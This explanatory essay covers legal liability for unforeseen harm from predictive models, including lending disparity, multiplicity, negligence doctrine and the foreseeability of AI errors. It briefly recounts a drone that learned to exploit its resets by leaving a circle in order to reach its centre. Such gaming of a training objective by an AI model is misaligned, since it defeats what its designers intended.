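# Liability for unforeseen harm from predictive models

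## How a model is tested and used, and where the question arises

A predictive model is a rule that a computer program derives from past records. A firm uses it to estimate something not yet known about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a patient will need more care. Lenders, employers, landlords and hospitals use these estimates to decide whom to select. A firm normally tests a model before relying on it, but the test can only cover people whose records the firm already holds, and those who come later may fare differently. If the model then harms some of them, or treats two groups more unequally than the tests showed, a court may have to decide whether the firm is liable for a result it did not foresee.

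A hypothetical US mortgage lender has two equally accurate candidate models, h1 and h2. It tests both on the records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Each model approves 60% of the men and 52% of the women, a gap of 8 percentage points. Nothing in the file favours either model, so the lender picks h1 arbitrarily. It then uses h1 on applications from 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and the gap is 9 points. An analyst later runs h2 on the same 20,000 applications and finds that it would have produced a gap of 7 points.

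| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, in testing | 600 of 1,000 | 520 of 1,000 | 8 points |
| h2, in testing | 600 of 1,000 | 520 of 1,000 | 8 points |
| h1, in use | 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,100 of 10,000 | 9 points |
| h2, rerun on the same people | 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,300 of 10,000 | 7 points |

With h2, the lender would have approved 200 more women and no fewer men. The numbers are illustrative, but the situation comes from *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025), a paper by computer scientists for a symposium on computer science and law. The paper describes a firm that cannot tell two models apart, deploys one, and later has reason to think the other was less discriminatory.

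### How the lender builds and tests its models

The lender starts with its pre-deployment data, the records it has when it builds and chooses a model. Each record lists what the lender knew about an applicant, such as income, debts and credit history, and whether that person later repaid. In training, a program searches for a rule whose predictions match those outcomes.

A rule can match its training records too closely, which is called overfitting. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of a pool of runners in which the slower ones happen to prefer red sneakers. A coach who selects by sneaker colour will choose badly from the next pool. The equivalent in a loan file might be a cluster of defaults among people who happened to apply in the same week. The standard precaution is to keep some records out of training, as with the lender's 2,000 test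 records. Neither model has learned from these held-out data, so the scores on them are a fair guide to how each model will do on new people.

Test results are only a guide to how a model will perform on new applicants. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses Q(h) for a model's result across the whole population from which applicants come, which the firm never observes, and Q̂(h) for its result on a particular sample. The two 8-point gaps in the lender's test are both values of Q̂, so the two models' values of Q may still differ. With 1,000 people per group, the test can easily miss a real difference of a point or two. Before it deploys a model, the lender needs a projection, which is a reasonable expectation of how each model will do on people it has not yet seen.

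Accuracy, one of two measurements in the lender's test, is the share of predictions that turn out to be right. Suppose each model is right about 1,700 of the 2,000 held-out people, or 85%. Accuracy can make a model look better than it is, since a rule that approves everyone is 95% accurate wherever 95% of borrowers repay. Lenders therefore use other measures too. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors in US lending. They found that some teams relied on plain accuracy, others on statistics of how well a model separates defaulters from the rest, and others on forecasts of dollars lost. Two models that score the same on one of these measures may score differently on another.

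The other measurement is disparity. A model's selection rate for a group is the share of that group it approves, and the disparity is the difference between two groups' selection rates:

Δ(h) = SR₁(h) − SR₂(h) = 60% − 52% = 8 percentage points.

To compute it, the lender needs only the model's decisions and each person's group. The group is sometimes harder to obtain, because lenders are wary of collecting customers' race. In a paper, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, gave many of them tacit permission to estimate race statistically from surnames and addresses. Many of the lenders in the study by Black and colleagues also keep demographic data away from the people who build models and leave the fairness test to a separate team. One engineer described modellers who were told to change a model but were not allowed to see the analysis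 that had counted against it. In a firm run that way, the team that chose h1 might never have seen the 8 points.

### Why two equal models can treat people differently

The lender's two models are an example of model multiplicity, in which many equally accurate models make different decisions about individuals and groups. h1 and h2 are each wrong about 300 of the 2,000 held-out people, but not necessarily the same 300. The difference can come from something as trivial as the random number that starts the training program. Hays and colleagues list other sources, including which records happen to be in the training set and the order in which the program reads them.

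The effect on individuals can be large. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun examined a model that a practitioner might have deployed and found a competing model that gave conflicting predictions for 17% of the people. They also found that the rate of conflicting predictions can differ significantly between protected groups, so a choice the developer may not know it is making can affect some groups more than others. The 17% figure does not by itself measure how much two models differ in disparity between groups, because reversals in opposite directions can cancel out within a group.

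In practice, a lender may have many more candidate models than h1 and h2. Most of the lenders described to Black and colleagues look for a fairer model by removing one input at a time and retraining, which produces a modest number of versions. A few build thousands of candidates and choose the one with the least disparity among those whose performance is within 1 or 2% of the best.

### What changes once a model is in use

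Deployment begins when the lender starts deciding real applications with h1. From then on, the lender accumulates post-deployment data, which are records of the people the model was used on and, in time, of what happened to them. The lender can calculate selection rates as soon as it has made the decisions. It can also calculate them for h2, because running a model on old applications requires only the applications. Accuracy takes much longer to measure. A mortgage may run for years before it goes bad, and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. The analyst in the example can therefore report a gap of 7 points for h2 but has no comparable figure for its accuracy on the same people.

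The applicants may also differ from the people in the old records. Distribution shift is any difference between the people or conditions a model was built on and those present when it is used. A held-out test is poor protection against it. Barocas and colleagues point out that developers commonly split one existing dataset in two, and the halves resemble each other far more than either resembles the future population. If all the lender's records come from two cities and a period of low interest rates, so do its held-out records. A shift may even be built into the test, because the lender has repayment records only for people it lent to, while h1 has to assess everyone who applies.

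Equal test scores can also mislead because models with equally strong held-out results can behave very differently in deployment. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), with examples including medical imaging and the prediction of clinical risk from health records. They distinguish this problem from a mismatch between training and deployment. It arises because the same training process can produce many different models with equally strong held-out scores.

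The table alone does not show why the figures changed from 8 and 8 to 9 and 7. The smaller test sample may have hidden an existing difference, the applicants may have changed in a way that affected the two models differently, or the later figures may be partly due to chance.

### What a firm may fail to foresee

"Unforeseen harm" covers results of quite different kinds, and a firm's position differs from one to the next.

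The smallest harm is a single wrong decision. A woman who would have repaid applies for a mortgage, and h1 refuses her. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an insurer quotes a highly skilled driver a high price because owners of bright red sports cars tend to have accidents, a generalisation that is sound for the group but wrong for this driver. The lender knew before it deployed h1 that roughly 15% of the model's predictions would be wrong. It could not have known that the prediction for this applicant would be one of them, and because it refused the loan, it will probably never find out.

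A group-level result shows up only when someone adds up many decisions. The best-known example comes from a health system that used an algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and colleagues found that the algorithm underestimated how much Black patients would benefit. The developers had trained it to predict healthcare costs, apparently as a stand-in for healthcare needs, but Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other races because of disparities in who seeks and receives care. Barocas and colleagues suggest that the health system may instead have wanted to cut costs, in which case the choice to predict them was deliberate.

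The lender's extra point of disparity is also a group-level result, but it differs from the hospital's in a way that bears on liability. Someone who asked what healthcare costs measure could have found the hospital's problem before it affected any patient. On the facts given, h1 had no comparable flaw to find. The lender had looked at the right quantity, and the two models had tied.

The world the model works in can also change. Suppose the largest employer in the lender's region closes a year after deployment, and a long record of steady pay stops being a sign that a loan is safe. The model still relies on the old pattern. Here too the firm may have foreseen that some change would come, even if it couldn't predict when or in what direction. Lenders expect models to decay, and one vendor told Black and colleagues of firms that let performance slip by 2.5 or even 5% before they retrain. A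 firm can also cause the mismatch itself. In the first version of *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) mention a firm that trains a model on data from one country and deploys it in another, and they accept that a claimant could fairly question that choice.

### The claims, and the question left open

Three kinds of legal claim may follow from such results. In negligence, the claimant argues that the firm failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. In product liability, the claimant argues that a product was defective and caused harm, and seeks compensation from those who made or supplied it. In some cases the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. In discrimination, the claimant argues either that the firm treated people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex (disparate treatment),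 or that a neutral practice had unequal effects that the firm could not justify or could have avoided (disparate impact).

The lender in the example mainly faces the last of these, disparate impact. A woman whom h1 refused can point to the 9-point gap. If the lender answers that it needs an accurate model, she can offer h2 as a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the lender's needs equally well with a smaller disparity.

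The example concerns mortgages because the law on other consumer credit is in dispute. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, reports that the CFPB has removed disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with effect from 21 July 2026. Black and colleagues note that the change leaves open whether the Act itself prohibits disparate impact, and that courts have consistently found that it does. Two organisations represented by the National Consumer Law Center sued over the new rule on 29 October 2026, according to the Center's press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Mortgage applicants can also rely on the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that this Act allows disparate-impact claims, as the housing coalition NLIHC explains in its *Memo to Members*.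 The federal housing department has proposed to withdraw its own disparate-impact regulations and leave the interpretation of the Fair Housing Act to the courts.

Whether h2 counts against the lender depends on which data the court uses. The two models have the same disparity on the pre-deployment data, so the claimant cannot show that h2 was better, but h2's disparity is 2 points smaller on the later data. Laufer and colleagues say the later data plainly help to improve the lender's future decisions, since h2 will more likely than not have the smaller disparity on future applicants too. They are much more reluctant to use those data to decide whether the lender did wrong. In the March 2025 version of their paper, they ask whether doing so would make a firm liable for "consequences they could not have reasonably foreseen".

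A consequence is reasonably foreseeable if a careful person in the firm's position should have anticipated it, given what could be known at the time. The lender did foresee a disparity by that measure, because a disparity of 8 points had appeared in its own test. But it could not have foreseen from the data it held that h2 would turn out better than h1. A court could treat either of these as the "consequence" in question, and the lender's prospects depend heavily on which the court chooses.

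Laufer and colleagues wrote that they would not try to resolve the tension between discouraging bad practices and improving them for the future. They added that a court adopting a definition of a less discriminatory algorithm will have to deal with this tension, openly or not.

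## What negligence law means by foreseeable harm

Whether a consequence was foreseeable often depends on how a court describes it, and judges in negligence cases have argued about such descriptions for about a century. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists five things a claimant in negligence has to prove: a duty of care, breach of that duty, factual causation, proximate causation and injury. Foreseeability matters to duty, breach and proximate causation, but not to injury or to factual causation, which is whether the harm would have happened anyway.

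| Element | What the court has to decide | Who decides in a US court |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did the defendant owe this claimant any care, given the harm that was foreseeable? | Judge |
| Breach | Did the defendant take the precautions that a reasonable person would have taken against foreseeable harm? | Jury |
| Proximate cause | Was the claimant's injury of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk? | Jury |

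The division between judge and jury matters because a judge who finds no duty can end a case before a jury hears it. In England, a judge normally decides all three questions.

### Duty: who was at risk

The best-known American case on duty is the New York Court of Appeals' *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928). A man carrying a small parcel wrapped in newspaper jumped onto a moving train, and two railway guards helped him aboard. They dislodged the parcel, which fell onto the rails. The fireworks inside it exploded, and the shock threw down some scales at the other end of the platform. The scales struck Helen Palsgraf.

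Chief Judge Cardozo held that the railway had not been negligent towards Palsgraf. The guards might have wronged the man with the parcel, but they could not tell from its appearance that it endangered someone standing many feet away. Cardozo wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed". When Palsgraf asked for a rehearing, the New York Court of Appeals replied that she would have lost even if she had stood somewhat nearer, because nobody knew that the parcel held explosives.

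Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes the world at large a duty not to create unreasonable danger, and that a person who breaches it wrongs whoever is in fact hurt. He would have limited liability at a later stage, when deciding proximate cause.

Most US states treat foreseeability as relevant to duty, according to Abungu, but courts in Arizona, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Kentucky have removed it from their analysis of duty. The change follows the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US tort law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers. Supporters of the change argue that juries should decide foreseeability because it depends on the facts of each case.

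The states that kept foreseeability apply it in different ways. Abungu cites a survey of all US jurisdictions by the law professor Jonathan Cardi, who found that most courts look at the particular claimant's injury or risk. Only a handful consistently ask more generally whether conduct like the defendant's creates some range of risk. A claimant hurt in an unusual way has a better chance of reaching a jury in those few states.

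A hospital that uses a predictive model on its own patients can rarely dispute that it owes them a duty of care. A company that built the model and never met the patient has more room to dispute this, but the lack of a contract with the patient would not be enough. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 case about a car, Cardozo rejected that kind of defence and held that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care to anyone whom a carelessly made product would foreseeably injure.

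### Breach: how much care was enough

Once there is a duty, the jury compares the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person in the same circumstances. As Rane (2024) points out in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, a reasonable person would not text while driving, even though the average person occasionally may. A firm therefore cannot defend limited testing just by showing that its competitors test no more. Abungu notes that courts have often held that an industry's customary practice fell short of reasonable care.

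The jury weighs how likely an injury was, how serious it might be, and what the defendant could have done to prevent it. Judge Learned Hand turned these considerations into a formula in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). The *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, broke away from a Manhattan pier and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak.

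The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended. Hand used P for the probability that a barge would break away, L for the gravity of the resulting injury and B for the burden of adequate precautions. The owner would be liable if

B < P × L,

which means that the precaution would have cost less than the harm to be expected without it.

Hand had no figures to put into the formula and decided the case on its circumstances. The January days were short, the wartime harbour was busy, and the attendant had been away for 21 hours without an excuse. Hand held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. As a result, the owner could recover only two thirds of its losses from the sinking.

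The formula is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a hospital plans to introduce a triage score, a model that estimates how urgently each patient arriving in the emergency department needs a doctor. A further test on the records of 5,000 recent patients would cost $60,000. The hospital's staff estimate a 2% chance that the model has a hidden fault that will seriously injure a patient in the first year, and they value that injury at $4 million. The expected harm is

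P × L = 0.02 × $4,000,000 = $80,000.

A hospital should compare the cost of the test with the harm it would actually prevent. If the test were certain to find the fault, a careful hospital would pay for it. If it would find only half of such faults, it would prevent an expected $40,000 of harm, and the hospital could reasonably decline. But if another hospital reported trouble with the same model, and the staff raised their estimate of the risk from 2% to 5%, the same test would prevent an expected $100,000 of harm.

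| Chance of a harmful fault | Share of faults the test would find | Expected harm prevented | Cost of test | Careless to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | $80,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| 2% | Half | $40,000 | $60,000 | No |
| 5% | Half | $100,000 | $60,000 | Yes |

Foreseeability enters the calculation through P, the probability of injury that a careful person would have estimated beforehand. An injury that nobody could have anticipated adds almost nothing to P, however severe. P is also the hardest number to obtain for a predictive model, because testing is the main way to find out how often the model fails. A hospital that has hardly tested its model may believe P is low only because it has not looked for failures. That belief will not protect the hospital if a reasonable hospital would have known P was higher.

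P covers every injury that the conduct might cause, including those that never happen. Abungu repeats Cardi's example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because they exposed other people to the same dangers. Likewise, a hospital that skips a worthwhile test of its model is careless even if the model never hurts anyone, although nobody can sue until it does.

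### Proximate cause: which harms count

Proximate cause, also called scope of liability, limits a careless defendant's liability to the kinds of harm whose risk made the conduct careless.

English law once had a harsher rule. In the *Polemis* case of 1921, stevedores carelessly let a board fall into a ship's hold. The board caused a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the spark, but the Court of Appeal held those responsible for the stevedores liable because the fire resulted directly from the carelessness.

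The Privy Council, a court in London hearing an appeal from Australia, displaced this rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), which lawyers call *The Wagon Mound* after the ship. The ship's crew had carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil spread to a wharf about 600 feet away where men were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work, made enquiries and decided that it was safe to continue. According to the Privy Council, molten metal from the wharf ignited cotton waste floating in the oil two days after the spill. The oil caught fire, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

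The trial judge had found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, a minor harm for which the owners claimed nothing. Under *Polemis*, carelessness that caused some foreseeable damage was enough to make the defendant pay for the fire too. The Privy Council rejected that rule and held that a defendant is liable only for damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen".

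The word "kind" is hard to apply because a court can describe the same damage narrowly or broadly. Fouling and fire are different kinds of damage if described that way, but both are also damage to a wharf from spilled oil. If the judges had used the broader description, the wharf's owners would have had a much stronger claim.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords took a broader view of foreseeable harm. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had gone for tea, leaving an open manhole under a tent with lighted paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole. Some of the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the boy fell in and was severely burned. The Scottish courts had rejected the claim because, as the experts agreed, nobody would have expected an explosion.

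In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), the House of Lords allowed the appeal of a boy who was burned in an explosion caused by a workmen's paraffin lamp. The workmen should have foreseen that a child might play with a lamp and get burned, so neither the explosion nor the severity of the burns excused them. Lord Reid called the lamp "a known source of danger" that had "behaved in an unpredictable way". A claimant can therefore succeed without showing that anyone could have foreseen the exact sequence of events or the extent of the injury.

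Later that year, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), the England and Wales Court of Appeal refused to extend this reasoning. A factory worker had accidentally knocked an asbestos cement cover into a bath of molten salt at 800 degrees Celsius. A minute or two later, the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. His lawyer argued that splashes were a foreseeable danger and that the eruption was only a more dramatic splash. The court held that it was a different kind of accident, caused by a chemical change that nobody had reason to suspect. Factories had used such covers for more than 20 years.

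Only the boy won, and he seems to have won because the Post Office had failed to guard against the very danger that hurt him. In the factory case, the known danger was a splash that could reach about a foot from the bath, and no such splash occurred. The type of injury does not explain the different outcomes, because both claimants were burned by something known to be hot.

When a natural force or another person also contributed to the harm, the Restatement (Third) limits liability to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (quoted in Kowert, 2017, *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*). To apply this risk standard, a court identifies the precaution the defendant should have taken and the dangers that called for it, then checks whether the claimant's injury came from one of those dangers. The court can ignore any detail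 that would not have changed the need for the precaution.

A 1949 Mississippi case, *United Novelty v. Daniels*, illustrates this. *The Flaming Rat Case*, a post on the legal blog Abnormal Use, describes a worker who was cleaning a machine with gasoline in an 8-by-10-foot room with a gas heater that had a pilot light. An explosion killed him. The theory at trial was that a rat soaked in gasoline had run out from under the machine, caught fire at the heater and run back. The jury held the employer liable, and the Mississippi Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

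Law schools present the case as proof of how far foreseeability can stretch, since nobody could have predicted the rat. According to Abnormal Use, however, the court said that the rat did not matter, and relied on the employer's failure to warn workers against using gasoline near a flame and to enforce such a rule. The risk standard leads to the same result, because gasoline should be kept away from flames precisely because it may explode, which is what happened.

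Under the risk standard, the parties can still dispute how broadly to describe a danger. Abungu expects claimants to describe the risk of an AI system in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular chain of events. US courts have not settled this question in the claimant's favour, and a claim can still fail at this stage if the harm arose through an unexpected chain of events.

### A triage score described in two ways

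Suppose the hospital uses its triage score to decide who waits, without any check by a nurse. A man arrives in shock, with blood pressure too low for a newly installed monitor to measure. The monitor leaves the entry blank, and the model treats blank entries as normal, so it gives him a low priority. He waits three hours and dies of internal bleeding that prompt surgery would have stopped.

Described broadly, a seriously ill patient died because the model underestimated how urgently he needed care. Any hospital could foresee that, since triage is meant to stop dangerously ill patients from waiting too long. A more detailed description is that the patient died because a new monitor produced a blank that the model misread. The hospital may honestly say that nobody on its staff had imagined this.

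The choice of description barely affects duty, because the hospital owes care to all its patients. It matters more to breach, where the relevant description depends largely on the precaution the man's family says the hospital should have taken. They might argue that a nurse should have checked every low score. This would guard against any serious underestimate, whatever its cause, so the family would not need to show that blank entries were foreseeable. P in the Hand formula would then be the chance of any such underestimate.

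If the family argues only that the hospital should have tested the model with the new monitor, its task is harder, because it must show that a careful hospital would have realised that a change of equipment could disturb the model. P would then be the probability of only those faults that this test could have revealed, and the hospital might win if that probability was remote.

The family's choice of precaution also affects proximate cause. If the hospital was careless because it had no nurse checking the scores, the danger that made this careless was delayed treatment, which is what killed the man. The blank entry would then be like the explosion in *Hughes*, an unexpected cause of an expected harm. The comparison with *Doughty*, which the hospital would prefer, seems weak because the factory had no reason to suspect the cover, while every hospital knows that a triage score can be wrong.

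A different accident would fall outside the risk. If part of the ceiling had collapsed on the man while he waited, he would have been there because of the model's error, but the danger of falling ceilings is not a reason to check triage scores. Lord Reid used a falling ceiling in *Hughes* to make a similar point.

Another person's mistake may also come between the model and the harm. Kowert imagines a hospital whose software wrongly recommends surgery, after which an anaesthesiologist gives the patient a fatal dose. The software's developer could argue that the overdose was a superseding cause, meaning an intervening event so unforeseeable that it relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. Kowert thinks that this defence is ceasing to block liability completely and that courts will more often divide the fault between the parties. The defence is weakest when the intervening act is what the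 defendant should have guarded against. Kowert quotes an example from Judge Richard Posner, in which a hospital that fails to watch patients it knows to be suicidal cannot escape liability by blaming the suicide.

### Why lending and hiring models seldom lead to negligence claims

A woman wrongly refused a mortgage because of an error by the lender's model has a different claim from the dead man's family. She may have lost money or the chance to buy a house, but she has suffered no physical injury or property damage. Lawyers call this pure economic loss. With some exceptions, courts in the United States and England recognise no duty to take care to avoid causing it. Foreseeability alone is therefore not enough for her claim, even though any lender can foresee that refusing a good applicant may cost her money.

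One reason for the limit is that financial losses spread easily. A ship that blocks a harbour may cost thousands of businesses money while they wait for goods, and a duty to all of them could ruin a defendant for one small mistake. People can also often deal with financial risks in advance through contracts or insurance. Courts and scholars tend to regard money as less important than physical safety. Abungu reports broad agreement that tort law protects the body, property and reputation more strongly than purely financial interests, and confines the article's proposals to personal injury.

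The main exceptions are for defendants who took on some responsibility for the claimant's financial interests, as a professional adviser does for a client. One of Kowert's hypothetical cases comes close to this: an investment banker recommends stocks from an AI-generated list without further research, and the buyers lose thousands of dollars. A lender or employer assessing an applicant is not normally that person's adviser. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that a lender owed a borrower no duty in negligence to handle a loan modification application carefully.

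Even if the court recognised a duty, the woman would struggle to show that choosing h1 was careless, because the lender's two models had tied in testing. To prove that this choice caused her loss, she would also need to show that h2 would have approved her. That model would have approved 200 more women in total, but it might have refused some whom h1 accepted. Her loss could also be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. If another lender offered her a $300,000 mortgage at half a percentage point more, she would pay about $1,500 in extra interest in the first year.

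A rejected job applicant faces much the same obstacles, but someone injured by an employee whom a hiring model approved may have a stronger claim. If a trucking company's model approves a driver with a record of drunk driving, and the driver then hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian has a physical injury and can argue that the company was careless in hiring the driver.

The gap of 9 percentage points between men and women does little to help the mortgage applicant's negligence claim. As Cardozo insisted in *Palsgraf*, a claimant must show a wrong to herself, and a difference between two groups does not establish one. To base a claim on that gap, she must use discrimination law.

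## Whether a model's errors are foreseeable

A patient injured because a triage score was wrong can sue in negligence, while a borrower who has lost only money usually cannot. Some legal scholars nevertheless expect injured patients to lose many of these cases. A model's errors can surprise both its builders and its users, and these scholars argue that if nobody could have foreseen an error, nobody was careless, so the patient gets no compensation.

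### The argument for a gap

The argument has three steps:

1. A firm is liable in negligence only for harm that it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.
2. A learned model makes errors that neither its developer nor its user could have foreseen.
3. When one of those errors injures someone, therefore, neither the developer nor the user is liable in negligence.

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) argues that some AI systems fail the legal test of foreseeability altogether. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the more moderate claim that AI systems make unusual and sometimes unforeseeable errors, while the traditional categories of tort law assume foreseeable ones. It argues that this "foreseeability gap" causes many of the difficulties in applying tort law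 to AI.

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), the law professor Andrew Selbst concentrates on tools that advise a person, such as a doctor, and accepts that most of what they do is legally foreseeable. Depending on the element of negligence, courts ask whether the category of harm, the risk or the claimant was foreseeable. Selbst finds that these tools raise no new difficulty on any of the three.

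Selbst uses AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to show how a category of harm can be foreseeable even when the specific error is not. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program made an excellent move that nobody had predicted, and that was so strange one expert took it for a mistake. It was still a move in Go, whereas a bomb threat to stop the match would have been unpredictable in a very different way. Similarly, when a diagnostic tool fails, it causes the injuries that doctors already associate with a wrong diagnosis.

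A human user can also block the most bizarre risks. Selbst borrows the example of a drone that its trainers wanted to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and put it back in the middle, so the program learned that leaving the circle was the fastest way to the centre. A human pilot told to leave the circle to reach its centre would see that the instruction made no sense. The potential claimants also stay the same, since a hospital's patients are the same people with or without the tool.

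The user often cannot foresee which of a model's recommendations will be wrong. Suppose a tool tells a doctor that her patient has a rare disease she had not considered. Developers build such tools to find patterns that doctors miss, so her disagreement is weak evidence of an error. She may learn that the tool was wrong only when the patient comes to harm. If the tool recommends a personalised treatment, she may never learn whether it was the right one, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on a different treatment.

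Selbst concludes that the doctor's decision to use the tool is the one that matters. If that decision was reasonable, a court cannot later call the doctor careless for missing an error that no human could have detected. The court could make her pay for all such errors, which would be strict liability (liability without fault), or for none of them. Selbst thinks courts are unlikely to choose strict liability, so he expects injured patients to go uncompensated. On this account, the claim fails mainly at breach, because the doctor could not have caught the error by taking more care.

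Some errors are easier to catch than others. Selbst describes a study in which Rich Caruana and colleagues built a model to predict deaths from pneumonia, using a rule that people could read. The rule treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital's records, probably because they notice breathing problems early and receive emergency treatment. But any doctor would recognise the danger of sending them home, and Selbst accepts that a doctor who failed to overrule the model could be liable for malpractice. If the rule had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, doctors would not have known whether to trust it.

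### What an error rate makes foreseeable

The claim that nobody can foresee a model's errors is much weaker for a large number of decisions than for a single one. Suppose a triage score is wrong for 1% of patients and a hospital uses it on 100,000 people a year. The expected number of errors is

0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000.

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, and the total will fall between roughly 940 and 1,060 about 95% of the time. The hospital can therefore predict approximately how many patients will be affected, though not which ones.

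That prediction assumes that the 1% figure is right for the patients the hospital actually treats and that the errors do not share a cause. For example, a new monitor that sends blank readings to the model could cause hundreds of errors in a week.

Harm can be foreseeable even if the defendant does not know who will be hurt. A bus company that never services its brakes can foresee a crash without knowing which bus will crash, and it would be careless even if it had thousands of buses. Servicing the brakes is an obvious precaution, but the precaution against a model's errors may not be as obvious. The foreseeable number of errors supports a finding of breach only if the claimant can identify a precaution that would have reduced it at a reasonable cost.

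It can be difficult to establish whether a model's errors are foreseeable. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) considers strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI. One reason, given in a summary of that article, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, is that the claimant has to identify a reasonable course of action that would have prevented the injury, and under current law "simply not building or deploying" the system does not count.

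Suppose the triage score's 1,000 errors are all dangerous underestimates. Ten lead to serious injuries, which the hospital values at $4 million each, so the expected harm is $40 million a year. The score gives low priority to 60,000 patients, and the hospital considers two ways of checking them.

| Precaution, compared with no check | Yearly cost | Share of injuries prevented | Expected harm prevented | Careless to omit? |
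|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse looks at each low-priority patient | $1.2 million | 30% | $12 million | Yes |
| A doctor examines each low-priority patient | $18 million | 40% | $16 million | No |

Seven serious injuries a year would still happen with the nurse's check in place. The hospital can foresee all seven, yet it is not careless towards those patients unless someone can point to a further precaution that is worth its cost.

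A hospital that omits the nurse's check is careless, but each patient still has to prove that the check would probably have prevented the injury. A figure of 30% is not enough by itself, so the patient needs evidence about his own case. The man in shock from the earlier example has it, because a nurse who looked at him would have seen how ill he was, but a patient bleeding internally without visible symptoms may not. Some US states make this easier in medical cases by awarding damages for the lost chance of a better outcome.

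An overall error rate is also too crude for the Hand formula. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) distinguishes false alarms, which lead to unnecessary follow-up, from missed cases, which can do serious harm. If 900 of the 1,000 errors were false alarms, the expected injuries would be far fewer than if 900 were missed emergencies. A developer can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so a claimant may be able to argue that the developer struck the wrong balance.

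An overall error rate can hide differences between groups. If a model is wrong for 0.5% of 80,000 patients and 3% of the other 20,000, it makes 400 errors in the larger group and 600 in the smaller one. A hospital that knows these rates may find that an extra check is worth its cost only for the smaller group. But Selbst sees no duty in negligence law to distribute errors fairly, so the difference alone would not be negligence.

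Whether it was careless to adopt the model depends partly on what it replaced. If the model makes 1,000 dangerous errors and triage nurses working alone would have made 2,000, the decision to adopt it is hard to criticise. If the nurses would have made only 500, adopting the model may itself be the breach. The claimant could then argue that the nurses would have made fewer dangerous errors without it, which is a stronger argument than a general objection to using AI. Herbosch says that choosing a system clearly unsuitable for its purpose is generally likely to be negligent.

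Neither side may be able to prove how accurate the nurses were, because institutions do not always record human performance, as Herbosch notes. Herbosch also argues that a model no better than people may be reasonable if it is faster or makes a service more accessible. As models improve, however, matching human performance may no longer be enough.

### Foreseeing the category of harm

Herbosch's main answer to the gap argument is that negligence requires only the category of harm to be foreseeable. On this view, a hospital that relies on a triage score takes a familiar kind of risk, and the court must decide whether that risk was reasonable. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) similarly finds that AI has not displaced the traditional doctrines of foreseeability and proximate cause.

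Weil proposes that courts adopt a "capacious concept of foreseeability" when they decide proximate cause in AI cases. As Abungu explains the proposal, a developer would be liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if it could not have anticipated the specific harm. Under this rule, the hospital in the triage case could not avoid liability merely because nobody had imagined a blank reading from a new monitor.

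*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about lawyers who submit documents containing material that an AI system invented. It argues that such fabrication can follow in a calculable way from the system's design and the text it receives. A lawyer who relied on the output therefore cannot call the result an unimaginable surprise.

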